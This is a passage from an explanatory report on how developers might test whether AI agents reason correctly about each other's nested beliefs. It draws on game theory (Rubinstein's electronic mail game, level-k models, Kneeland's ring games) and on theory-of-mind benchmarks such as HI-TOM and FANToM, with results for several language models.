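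So a developer who tests orders 1 to k cannot rule out that committing is A's only reasonable choice, or that holding back is, however large k is and however precisely she measures each order. Weinstein and Yildiz also show that every hierarchy lies arbitrarily close to others with a single rationalizable action, and that this action stays the same under further small changes. An agent's choice may therefore be fully determined by beliefs above order k, which the test does not measure. Weinstein and Yildiz warn against concluding that few agents have more than one reasonable option, because "few" depends on how one measures the distance between hierarchies.

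Higher-order doubt can come from noisy estimates as well as from lost messages. Weinstein and Yildiz discuss a game from Carlsson and van Damme (1993) in which each agent has its own slightly noisy estimate of a payoff number θ. Committing together is worth θ, committing alone θ − 1, and holding back 0. The migration is this game with θ = 0.25, after subtracting 3 from each score and dividing by 4. If the noise is small and θ could have been low enough to make committing pointless or high enough to make it always worthwhile, an agent commits if its estimate is above 0.5 and holds back if it is below. So A and B hold back, even though each is nearly sure of θ and nearly sure that the other is too. But if the agents also share a very favourable public forecast of θ, it can affect their decisions enough to make committing the only reasonable choice even at θ = 0.25, although the noise in their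 own estimates is tiny by comparison.

A finite test can still rule out some actions. In an earlier paper, *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2003) imagine a researcher who observes only the first k orders of the players' beliefs. Leaving aside ties between options, she can rule out exactly the actions that k rounds of deletion remove, so the value of each extra order is easy to calculate. In Shi and Naumov's two-thirds game, five rounds of deletion left a single number, so five orders of correct belief about the payoffs settle the choice if the agents take each other's rationality for granted. In the migration, no round deletes anything, so the developer learns no more about A's choice from six orders than from one.

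### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on a richness assumption. For every action of every agent, there must be some payoff state in which that action is strictly better than all the agent's alternatives, whatever the others do. It is enough that, at some order, somebody could believe that somebody believes the state holds, even if no agent considers it likely. In the migration, an unsound format makes holding back dominant, and an old format about to stop working makes committing dominant.

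The richness assumption is strong in some settings. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, gives the example of an auction, where richness requires a state in which even an absurd bid is the best one. Bidders can then no longer take it for granted that everyone is rational and knows the rules. Penta drops the assumption and asks which actions can still become uniquely rationalizable after a small change in beliefs. He starts with the actions that are dominant in some possible state. He then repeatedly adds any action that is the unique best response to some belief under which the others choose only actions already in the set, until there are no more to add. An action in the final set can become the only rationalizable one under nearby beliefs if it is a best response to a belief that the others also choose from that set.

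Suppose A and B both take it for granted that committing alone never pays. Then holding back is the only action that can be dominant, which it is when the format is unsound. The unique best response to a partner that holds back is to hold back too, so Penta's set never grows beyond that one action. Doubt can still force the agents to hold back, as in Rubinstein's game, but it can't force them to commit.

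In other games, very little uncertainty is enough to recreate the full problem. Penta describes two people who each propose 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1 as the quantity of a public good. The quantity provided is the average of their proposals, and both people want it to equal an unknown ideal. Only the proposals 0 and 1 are ever dominant. But someone who thinks the ideal is ¼ and expects the other to propose 0 should propose ½, and similar reasoning leads to every proposal on the list. Nearby beliefs can therefore single out any of the rationalizable proposals, just as they could under richness.

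A developer may also know more than Weinstein and Yildiz's researcher, who sees the agents' beliefs but not how they came about. In a system she built, she knows how often messages fail and how often formats are unsound. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that this matters. Their example of agents who always commit works only if the unusual state was fairly likely to begin with. Rubinstein's result is harder to avoid. In his game with the payoffs 1 and −2, even if the format is unsound on only 1% of nights, a B that hears nothing gives an unsound format a probability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0099), about 0.5025. B therefore holds back, and the rest of the argument follows.

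The effect of doubt also depends on what the agents are unsure about. In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) studies agents that agree on the payoffs but are unsure whether one of them will see the other's action before choosing. An agent's leading action is the one it would pick if it moved first, in full view of its partner. Wang proves that one can safely narrow the prediction for each agent to its own leading action and its best response to its partner's leading action. In the migration, both are committing, since a partner that sees A migrate will follow. Doubts about who can see what, unlike doubts about the format, therefore never make committing unreasonable.

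### Agents that stop reasoning at some depth

Rubinstein doubted that his own result described people, because people do not reason by mathematical induction. Strzalecki modelled this by giving each agent a level, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can take. Each agent believes that its partner's level is lower than its own. A level-0 agent doesn't reason strategically, and in the simplest case it always commits. A level-1 agent expects its partner to do so, and therefore commits unless it has reason to think the format is unsound. Suppose A is at level 2, has sent one message and has heard nothing back. A has to consider both that B may be at level 1, and would hold back if it had heard nothing, and that B may be at level 0, and would commit anyway.

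Limited reasoning alone does not make all agents cooperate. If each agent assumes its partner reasons exactly one level below it, the number of messages it needs before committing grows with its level. A level-10 A commits only once its system has sent six messages, which is few compared with the fifty or so sent on an average sound night. But a level-1,000 A would almost always hold back.

The result changes if high-level agents think that their partner may be at a much lower level. Let q be the probability an agent gives to facing a partner that would hold back if the last message went missing. With probability 1 − q, the partner commits either way. Committing is then worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−0.5075), which is positive as long as q is below about 0.663. Strzalecki proves that if agents don't become ever more convinced, as their level rises, that their partner is just below them, there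 is an equilibrium in which agents of every level commit after a fixed number of messages. This holds even if some agents can reason without limit, provided they make up less than a third of the population and know it. Those agents commit because their partners probably can't follow the induction.

If level-0 agents always hold back, every higher level holds back as well. If they commit at random, Strzalecki's results hold when the probability of committing is above two thirds.

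Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, apply the idea to the structure theorem. The theorem assumes that all agents have beliefs at every order and that this is common belief. Heifetz and Kets keep agents with beliefs at every order but let them allow, at some high order, that somebody might not have them. In their example, two investors are unsure whether conditions are good. If each gives good conditions a probability of 0.5, an investor's expected payoff is 0.5 if both invest, -0.5 if it invests alone, and 0 if it stays out. An investor with only first-order beliefs has no view of what the other believes, and acts as if the other could do anything. Both investing and staying out are reasonable for it, and they remain reasonable if its estimate changes slightly. Both are also reasonable for an investor who expects to face such a partner, and for one who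 expects to face that investor.

In a class of such models, every strict equilibrium is robust, meaning that small errors in the researcher's knowledge of the agents' beliefs don't overturn it. An equilibrium is strict if each agent would do worse by changing its choice alone. In the migration, committing together and holding back together are both strict equilibria. A developer whose agents fit one of these models could therefore learn by checking finitely many orders that committing is a reasonable choice for A. She would still need another reason, such as A's record, to expect A to commit.

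Limited depth of reasoning also helps to explain behavior in a related family of games, the coordinated attacks that economists use to model runs on a currency. Kneeland (2016), in *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, studies these games when players have public or private information about the payoffs. Models with limited depth predict the main experimental results, including the differences between public and private information, which standard equilibrium theory predicts incorrectly.

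### How people play

Strzalecki summarises an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which subjects played a version of the electronic mail game several times with changing partners and a cap on the number of messages. Rubinstein's proof predicted their behaviour badly at first and much better later. In the early rounds very few subjects held back from attacking, and nobody did after six or more messages. With experience, they wanted more and more messages before they would attack, until the number they wanted exceeded the cap. Strzalecki suggests that they may have revised their opinion of the other players' depth of reasoning, or had more time to analyse the game. The cap makes the game formally different from Rubinstein's, so the experiment is not an exact test of his proof.

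Other experiments compare public with private information. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014), Thomas and colleagues offered participants a guaranteed profit for working alone or a possibly larger one for working together, paid only if their partner also chose to work together. More of them tried to work together after a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than after a messenger had told both partners, or after each had learned them separately. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reports the same sensitivity to common knowledge in settings as varied as innuendo and decisions about whether to help a stranger. People evidently distinguish common knowledge from a few orders of shared knowledge, even though nobody can think through an infinite list of orders.

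People seem to recognise common knowledge partly by noticing that an event is public. In De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, 60 participants read stories about two characters, such as neighbours who see a car crash, and rated how certain they were that one of them held various nested beliefs. When the neighbours had witnessed the crash together, average certainty was 87.7% for the crash itself and between 72% and 77% for beliefs with two, four and six levels of nesting. Participants also judged whether a belief with 18 levels was justified, though the sentence describing it was too complex to follow. After reading about a public event, 63.3% accepted that it was. When only one character knew that the other knew, 23.3% still accepted it, although the story gave no grounds for it. In a second study, which used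 videos, the acceptance rates were 89.5% for a public event and 17.5% for a private one.

Tests should consider why an agent says yes at every order. If the event was public, the agent can correctly say yes without counting the levels. An agent that says yes at every order because the first few were true is making a mistake, and in the electronic mail game it would commit after a few confirmations. The mistake does no harm, and can even help, if the partner makes it too.

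### When the result threatens a test of AI agents

With the original migration payoffs, an agent that commits alone loses three times what it would gain if both committed, so a chain of automatic confirmations would lead fully rational agents to hold back. If a lone migrator scored 2, the loss would equal the gain, which is still just enough to make them hold back. If each half could read both formats for a night, and a lone migrator scored 2.9, A could commit even if it thought its last message had probably been lost. The belief orders that the test didn't reach would then matter much less.

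In the game with payoffs 1 and −2, the chain also depends on its first step, where B hears nothing from A and suspects that the format is unsound. If unsound formats were less than about half as common as lost messages, B could commit even without hearing from A, provided that A commits whenever the format is sound. Agents further along the chain would then have no reason to hold back.

If the payoffs allow the problem to arise, the developer needs to know how far the agents reason and how far they expect each other to. Two copies of one model, each told that its partner is a copy, may be the worst case, because each has reason to think its partner can follow any argument it can follow itself. In Kim's experiments, most models played the two-thirds game as if they expected very deep reasoning once the prompt described their opponents as AI models. A model could also reach Rubinstein's conclusion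 without working through the orders one by one, because his proof is in textbooks and an agent that recognises the game can adopt the result.

Agents that reason to only a limited depth are easier to test, provided they expect their partners to be limited too. A language model may have no thirtieth-order belief until somebody asks for one, and a belief it never forms can't affect its choice. The developer can look for the limit by showing A logs of exchanges in which 1, 5, 20 or 100 messages arrived before the silence, and recording whether it commits. She should then repeat the test, describing B as an unusually deep reasoner. If A commits from five messages on under both descriptions, the untested orders probably don't affect its choice. If the number of messages it needs keeps rising, she can turn off the automatic confirmations, so that A no longer expects a reply and has no reason to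 treat silence as bad news.

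## Theory-of-mind question tests

A developer who wants to know whether A can work out what B expects could ask A questions about it. Psychologists have tested children this way since the 1980s. They tell a short story in which somebody's belief no longer matches the facts, then ask what that person thinks or will do. These questions test theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. They are easy to ask and mark, and strong language models answer many of them correctly. But the model answers as a reader who knows more than anyone in the story, whereas A will be a participant without that extra knowledge.

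### How a false-belief question works

Ann, Ben and Cara are in the office when Ann puts a backup disk in the drawer. Cara goes home, and Ann and Ben move the disk to the cabinet together. Then Ben goes home, and Ann moves the disk to a box. After she leaves, the caretaker puts the disk on the shelf. Nobody hears about a move they missed.

| Order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where does Ann think the disk is? | In the box |
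| 2 | Where does Ann think Ben thinks it is? | In the cabinet |
| 3 | Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks it is? | In the drawer |

The first question is a useful test because Ann is wrong about the disk. If the caretaker had left the disk alone, a model could have answered correctly by ignoring Ann and reporting where the disk was. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) takes two rules for such tests from psychology. The answerer's knowledge must differ from the character's, and no process simpler than reasoning about the character's mind should be enough to find the answer.

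The rule against simpler processes is harder to keep at higher orders. If Ben and Cara had stayed until Ann put the disk in the box, the answer to all three questions would be "in the box", and a model could find it in one sentence of the story. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this with a question's effective order. They find the latest event that settles each part of the chain (what Ann thinks, what Ann thinks Ben thinks, and so on) and count the different events. The third-order question has an effective order of 3 in the original story and 1 in the changed one.

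Many published questions are easier than their labels suggest. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses generated stories in which five characters move objects around and sometimes lie about it, with questions from order 0 (where the object really is) to order 4. GPT-4 answered just under 60% of them correctly. When an answer counted only if the model also got every lower-order question about the story right, its score fell from nearly perfect at order 0 to nearly zero at order 4. An audit by You and colleagues found that only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of 4. For 85% of the 120, the correct answer was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's real location, so a model could get them right without any fourth-order reasoning.

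### Scores at high orders

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, compared models with adults. They wrote seven new stories of about 200 words by hand, each with 20 true-or-false statements, half about the characters' mental states and half about plain facts. They collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK whose first language was English, each of whom read one story and judged one statement.

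They count the reader as one of the minds involved, so what they call second order is first order in the disk story. The table uses their numbering and gives the percentage of mental-state statements answered correctly. Flan-PaLM is a Google model.

| | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 | All orders, 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9 | 82.1 | 98.2 | 82.1 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4 | 94.6 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
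| Flan-PaLM | 94.6 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 71.4 | 84.3 |

The three other models did much worse, and one of them answered "true" to everything. Street and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 beats adults at the sixth order, but their test found no significant difference there. People and GPT-4 differed significantly only at the fifth order, where people did better. Each order has only 14 statements, which the researchers presented in four ways. The human figures are based on the answer that most people gave to each statement, which hides individual mistakes.

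These models are now old, since the researchers queried Google's in February 2023 and OpenAI's in December 2023 and January 2024. By You and colleagues' count, the sixth-order statements also contain only three or four nested mental states, and their average effective order is 2. In 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three nested states, the story states outright what the character thinks about the others' thoughts.

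You et al. wrote a test of 1,000 questions whose effective order matches the number of nested beliefs, from one to five. In September 2026 they tested four recent models on it without extended reasoning. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% at the first order to 20.0% at the fourth. GPT-6 Sol fell from 92.0% to 32.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 69.5% to 16.0%. When the models could reason at length, they averaged 60.5% at the fourth order. Twenty volunteers who could not reread the stories scored 6.7% at that order, so the low scores don't put the models below people.

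Wrong answers were often correct for a shorter chain of beliefs than the one in the question. This was true of 75% of the wrong fourth-order answers from Gemma 4 31B, an open model. In the disk story, this would mean answering "cabinet" when the question is about Cara. An agent that makes this mistake might report what B thinks when asked what B thinks A expects.

Models did better when they had less to do in one step. In another condition, they only listed what happened, who saw it and who knew that others had seen it, and a short program worked out the answers from the list. With extended reasoning on, this raised fourth-order accuracy from 60.5% to 83.2%.

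*Mind Your Theory* (2024) makes a similar point in defence of the models, arguing that questions like HI-TOM's are hard because they require long reasoning, and that models do recognise how many minds a question involves. If so, a low score may mean that the model needs more room to reason, or a written record to reason from. A developer can give A both, but she should then test A with the same settings it will have on the night.

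### FANToM and its rerun

The FANToM benchmark uses conversations instead of stories. Kim and colleagues had a language model write 256 of them, in which people leave and come back. In one, Linda tells the others about her golden retriever while Kailey is out getting coffee. The questions are about what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, who could say what breed it is, and who knows that it is a golden retriever. The formats include yes or no, a choice of two answers, and a list of names.

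Kim and colleagues compare models with people using a score that counts a set of questions only if every answer, apart from the free-text one, is right. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3 out of 100, or 26.6 when told to think step by step. Graduate students scored 87.5.

A 2026 rerun tested newer models on 174 of the 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. Some of this gain may not reflect better reasoning, because the benchmark had been public for over two years and the models may have seen it in training. The rerun also used a small language model to mark the answers, whereas the original matched words and measured similarity between texts.

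The remaining gap between models and people is also hard to measure. The students passed 28 of 32 sets (87.5%), and with so small a sample the true figure could easily be ten points lower. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues thought redundant after the lists. Models therefore had to answer more questions correctly to pass a set, so the comparison probably overstates the gap.

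The newer models both overestimated and underestimated what characters knew or believed. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives, and Claude Opus 4.8 assumed Nathaniel knew about it. In another, Cash is present when Jada praises Tatianna for turning a challenge into an opportunity, but GPT-5.5 would not credit him with the matching belief without an explicit statement. In 2023, Kim and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to list people who didn't know something, but made most models more likely to leave out people who did.

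Overestimating what B knows would be worse for A than underestimating it, because A could end up migrating alone instead of just holding back.

Some of the official answers are doubtful. In one FANToM conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in, says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he thinks Nina does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena, which is at least as reasonable. In HI-TOM, each of the 600 questions appears twice, under different instructions, and You et al. found that for 138 of them the two copies have different official answers. A model that gives the same answer to both copies of such a question gets at least one wrong.

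### Do the answers come from one set of beliefs?

In FANToM, a model that correctly says what Kailey believes should also leave her off the list of people who know the dog's breed, since both answers depend on what she missed. But in 2023, models did much better at choosing between two stated beliefs than at listing who knew. Kim and colleagues call this partial success "illusory" theory of mind. The rerun found the same pattern in newer models, while the students did about equally well on each type of question.

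If a model took every answer from a single record of who knows what, and that record was right for 92% of the sets, it would pass about 92% of them on the strict score. If it instead worked out each of five answers separately, with an independent 92% chance of getting each one right, it would get all five right only about 66% of the time (0.92⁵). GPT-5.5's score of 67.4 is close to this, though its errors were surely not independent, and it did worse on some question types than others.

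The scores therefore give some reason to doubt that the answers come from a single belief model, but they don't rule it out. An AI could keep an accurate record of beliefs and still use it badly, for instance by leaving a name out of a list. Multiple-choice options can also help an AI that has no clear belief, because it can eliminate the ones that look wrong.

You et al. asked 900 of their questions both with and without seven answer options. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% without options and 92.4% with them. GPT-6 Sol scored about the same either way, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly worse with options. Opus 5.5's score without options clearly understated what it could work out, though its score with options may overstate it. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that strong models have more unified beliefs, but their experiments did not test nested beliefs.

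The developer could ask A "Does B expect you to commit?" and, in a separate run, "Which agents expect you to commit?" If the answers conflict, a good score in one format is weak evidence that A can track what B expects.

### Familiar stories and small changes

False-belief stories appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may have learned the answers in training. Michal Kosinski tried to prevent this by having an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write forty new stories. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do.

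However, a new story can still follow an old pattern. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed a detail in stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would think it held chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave chocolate a probability of 95%. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark himself thinks the cat is, the model gave the basket a probability of 99%.

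Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply. He also warns that publishing a set of altered stories lets later models train on them.

For this reason, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories using Ullman's types of change. They tested models including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1, which passed most of the stories. But nearly all the models failed when transparent containers let the returning character see the object, or when the object sat on top of a container instead of inside it. In one story, a flower is in plain view on a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that the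 owner would look where he had left the flower.

De Haan and colleagues think these changes are obvious only to someone who can picture the scene. Claude's remark suggests a simpler explanation, which is that it recognised the familiar story and gave the familiar answer. De Haan and colleagues also show that newer models are much harder to mislead, which they attribute to models finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new form of reasoning about minds.

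Kosinski defends the tests by arguing that if models pass the ones psychologists use on children, either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. Ullman replies that we also consider how an answer was produced. For example, people feel obliged to return a greeting from a person but not the same words from a recorded message. Street and colleagues accept that models may work differently from people, but argue that this alone is no reason to deny them an ability if the models' process is general and robust enough.

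Someone deploying A cares about generality and robustness, and can test for both by altering the stories. She could tell A that B received the message, then change the story so that B's inbox was full, or so that B restarted and lost its memory after reading the message. A's answer should change each time, but it should stay the same if she changes only the agents' names.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

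Even a model that robustly predicts what others will do may not act on its predictions. Matthew Riemer and colleagues, in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They say we take for granted that a person who can predict a partner will use the prediction, and they show that this assumption can fail for language models.

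In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which earns 1 per round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average. The researchers measure regret, which is how much less the model earns than the best reply would, so a random player's regret averages 1 per round.

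Llama 2 70B, an open model, predicted its partner's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.971, barely better than random play. A simple program that learned from the results of earlier rounds had a regret of 0.083. Even when the researchers told a later model, Llama 3 70B, what its partner was about to play, its regret was 0.238. A smaller model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of 0.074, but this rose to 0.906 against a partner whose moves depended on the model's own.

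Random play is the equilibrium strategy, so no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues argue that this makes sense against the worst possible opponent, but that the people and agents a model meets will often be far from optimal. They agree that further training would easily fix a model's play in these particular games. But most commercial services don't retrain a model for each partner, so it has to adapt from the text in its context. Riemer and colleagues also accept that prediction is enough for some systems, such as those that inform a human decision-maker.

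The gap can show up even within a question test. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on short stories followed by questions with two possible answers. The model identified what a character knew 99.4% of the time but predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its accuracy on predictions to 63.2%. This supports the view that models have more ability than they use, though the researchers caution that it doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. Llama 3.1 8B is small and old, so we can infer little about current frontier models from the size of its gap.

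In Juneja and colleagues' harder household tasks, the gap remained when models had to act with partners. Gemini-Pro answered an average of 63.3% of the questions about what its partners knew, but completed only 6.7% of the tasks.

### What a pass establishes

If agent A passes a well-made question test, it can work out nested beliefs as an outside observer, at least in stories like the ones tested. The test doesn't show that A holds any expectation about agent B when the two interact, or that A's choice will depend on one.

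A also faces difficulties that the questions leave out. A model reading a FANToM conversation sees everything each person said and has to ignore what Kailey missed, but A doesn't know whether B missed the message. The question also tells the model whose beliefs to think about, while A may get no prompt to think about B at all.

The answers are usually a place, a name, or a yes or no, but A needs to know whether the probability that B will commit is at least 0.75. You and colleagues note that their method does not yet cover uncertainty or partial trust. A model could answer every question about the disk correctly and still treat a 0.6 chance that its message arrived as high enough to commit.

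The developer can make the test more like A's real situation by writing the questions from A's position. She can give A the log it would have, with one sent message and no reply, and tell it how often the channel fails. Then she can ask how likely B is to expect A to commit, and check the answer against the failure rate. A wrong answer would reveal a problem before anything was at stake. If A answers correctly, she still has to give it the same log without the question and see whether it migrates.

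## Inferring an agent's depth of reasoning from its choices in games

The developer can put A in a game and watch what it chooses, instead of asking it what B expects. Economists have studied people this way since the 1990s. They look for games in which players who reason to different depths make different choices, so that a choice shows how deeply the player reasoned. Games test more than questions do, because A has to use its expectations to score well. But they are harder to interpret, because the developer sees only the action and has to guess at the belief behind it.

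### The same choice can come from different beliefs

In the two-thirds game with whole numbers from 0 to 100, each order of belief in the others' rationality lowers the highest sensible guess, as in Shi and Naumov's smaller version. The limit is 66 for a player who is merely rational, then falls to 43, 28 and 18. A guess of 17 therefore fits four steps of reasoning. But Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, point out that a player may choose 17 just because it is their birthday or favourite number.

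Even a carefully reasoned choice can mislead an observer about how deeply an agent reasoned. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) discusses a game in which two players each pick a number from 1 to 100 and try to hit half of the other's number. A player who reasons without limit picks 1, but so does a player who guesses that the other will pick 2 and takes a single step of reasoning from there.

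A player's choices can also understate her ability. Someone who could reason ten steps ahead should take only two if she thinks her opponent will take one. Her choice then shows what she expects of her opponent, but is little evidence of how far ahead she could reason against a cleverer one.

### Kneeland's ring games

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, reduced the ambiguity by comparing choices across pairs of games. A blog post about the experiment, *Identifying high-order rationality*, gives two payoff tables that show the idea. Suppose A and B each choose x, y or z, and A's score depends on both choices:

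| | B picks x | B picks y | B picks z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks x | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| A picks y | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| A picks z | 0 | 16 | 16 |

B's score depends on its own choice and that of a third player, C:

| | C picks x | C picks y | C picks z |
|---|---|---|---|
| B picks x | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| B picks y | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| B picks z | 6 | 10 | 8 |

Whatever C does, B scores most with x, so x is B's dominant action. If A sees this and expects B to be rational, it picks x and scores 20. But A also picks x if it ignores B's table and assumes B chooses at random, because x is then worth 14 on average, against 12 for y and about 10.7 for z. So A's choice in this game doesn't show whether it thought about B.

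A second game swaps the first and last rows of B's table, so that z becomes dominant, and leaves A's table unchanged. If A expects B to be rational, A should switch to y, which gives it 18 against z. If A assumes B chooses at random, it has no reason to change. Comparing A's choices in the two games therefore distinguishes between these beliefs, which one game could not do.

Kneeland extended the chain to four players in a ring. Each player's score depends on the next player's choice, with player 4's depending on player 1's. Only player 4 has a dominant action, and only player 4's table differs between the two games. Each subject chose an action in all four positions of both games and could see every table. A subject who is merely rational should change her choice between games only as player 4. If she also believes that others are rational, she should change it as player 3 too, and so on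 around the ring.

| Position in which the choice should change | What this takes | Subjects who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Player 4 | Being rational | 93% |
| Player 3 | Also believing that others are rational | 71% |
| Player 2 | Also holding second-order beliefs that others are rational | 44% |
| Player 1 | Also holding third-order beliefs that others are rational | 22% |

Economists often call the last row "fourth-order rationality" because they count the player's own rationality as the first order. If we count only expectations about others, it is third order.

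The method assumes that players don't respond to changes in payoffs that lie further round the ring than their reasoning reaches, which Kneeland calls an exclusion restriction. People don't always choose this consistently. In her data, in the *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015), 30 of the 116 subjects fitted a pattern at the first order or above only when she allowed for errors. Cerigioni and colleagues report that when Lim and Xiong later had people play the same ring games more than once, up to 77% changed at least one choice. A language model's output can also vary from run to run, so a developer who uses this method should first give A the same game several times and measure how often its choice changes.

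Playing a ring game may also teach the reasoning the game is supposed to measure, because the tables lead the player from one step to the next. To test this, Cerigioni and colleagues designed "e-ring" games, in which each player has private information and messages pass back and forth automatically, as in Rubinstein's electronic mail game. Subjects reached the top level more often in ring games than in e-ring games. Those who played the ring games first also did better in the e-ring games.

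### Limited ability or low expectations of others

Most of Kneeland's subjects stopped before the end of the ring, but this doesn't mean they couldn't reason further. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, give the example of a player who thinks her partner is probably rational, but sees a 0.2 probability that he picks whichever option could pay him 6, his lucky number. In one game, her best choice would pay 16 if she were certain he was rational. Given her doubt, that choice is worth 13.2 on average, and a different one is worth 15.2. So she chooses differently from a player who is certain her partner is rational, although she has thought carefully about how he decides.

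The researchers can still detect this kind of reasoning. When they relabel the partner's payoffs, his best option and his lucky option both change, so she has a reason to change her choice. If she thought he had no method, she would choose the same way in both games. Friedenberg and Kneeland found that at least 60% of their subjects reasoned further about their partners' methods than about their partners' rationality. Something other than limited ability kept these subjects from the textbook answer.

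Chen and colleagues removed subjects' doubt about their opponents' rationality by telling them that they were playing against fully rational computers. More subjects chose the equilibrium action against these computers than against the recorded choices of other people. A developer could do something similar for A by describing a partner that always reasons correctly and expects A to do so too. The result would be a closer measure of A's ability, but it would be less informative about what A does with an ordinary partner.

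### A different action for each depth

Kneeland's ring game measures up to four steps of reasoning, about as many as most people use. Language models may reason further, and the standard games were probably in their training data. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore sets out to build new games that can reveal deeper reasoning.

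An agent's depth of reasoning can be inferred using the level-k model, in which, as in one version of Strzalecki's, each player expects the others to be exactly one level below. A level-k player's action, a⁽ᵏ⁾, is therefore the best response to a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. A game is level-k distinguishable up to depth K if the actions a⁽⁰⁾, a⁽¹⁾, …, a⁽ᴷ⁾ are all different. If two depths lead to the same action, an observer can't tell them apart from the player's choice.

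A simple form of a negotiation game used in earlier tests of language models fails this condition. Two players each claim some of ten coins and keep their claims only if the total is at most ten. If a level-0 player claims seven, a level-1 player should claim the remaining three. The best response to a claim of three is seven, so a level-2 player behaves like a level-0 player, a level-3 player behaves like a level-1 player, and so on.

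In Zhang and Sarkar's own game, Ring 11–20, five players sit in a circle. Each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and scores that many points. A player gets 10 extra points if her number is exactly 3 below her left neighbour's, and 3 extra points if it is exactly 7 above her right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. Players at higher levels assume both neighbours are one level below them.

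If the neighbours pick 20, the best choice is 17, which scores 27. The best response to 17 is 14, and to 14 it is 11, which scores 21 and just beats the 20 points available without a bonus. The pattern then breaks. Against neighbours who pick 11, going 3 lower would score 8 + 10 = 18, and picking 20 would score 20. Picking 18, which is 7 higher than 11, scores 18 + 3 = 21. Continuing in this way gives

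20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

after which the best response is 20 again. The ten numbers are all different, so the game distinguishes depths 0 to 9. At depth 10 the answer is the same as at depth 0. Any game with finitely many actions must start to repeat at some depth, so no such game can reveal every level.

The jump from 11 to 18 also makes it possible to detect a model that is only extrapolating the pattern. A model that kept subtracting 3 after seeing the first few numbers would wrongly say 8 at depth 4. The sequences in Zhang and Sarkar's three other games mostly go up or down by a fixed amount, so a model could get those right without thinking about the other players.

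Even when different depths of reasoning lead to different choices, inferring a player's depth from her choice remains uncertain. A player may pick 14 because she likes the number, or because she expects her neighbours to pick 17 for some reason unrelated to levels. Zhang and Sarkar partly address this problem by telling the model how deeply its opponents reason, so that each trial has exactly one correct depth.

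### How four language models did

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on Ring 11–20, a two-player number game, an auction in which both bidders pay, and a prize-division game. Opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct depth ranged from 1 to 10. The prompt described the opponent's level in one condition, and in the other the model had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past actions, which contained some random variation. The table gives the percentage of correct choices when the level was described, then when it was inferred from the histories with the least random variation. The Ring 11–20 figures leave out depth 10.

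| | Number game | Auction | Prize division | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
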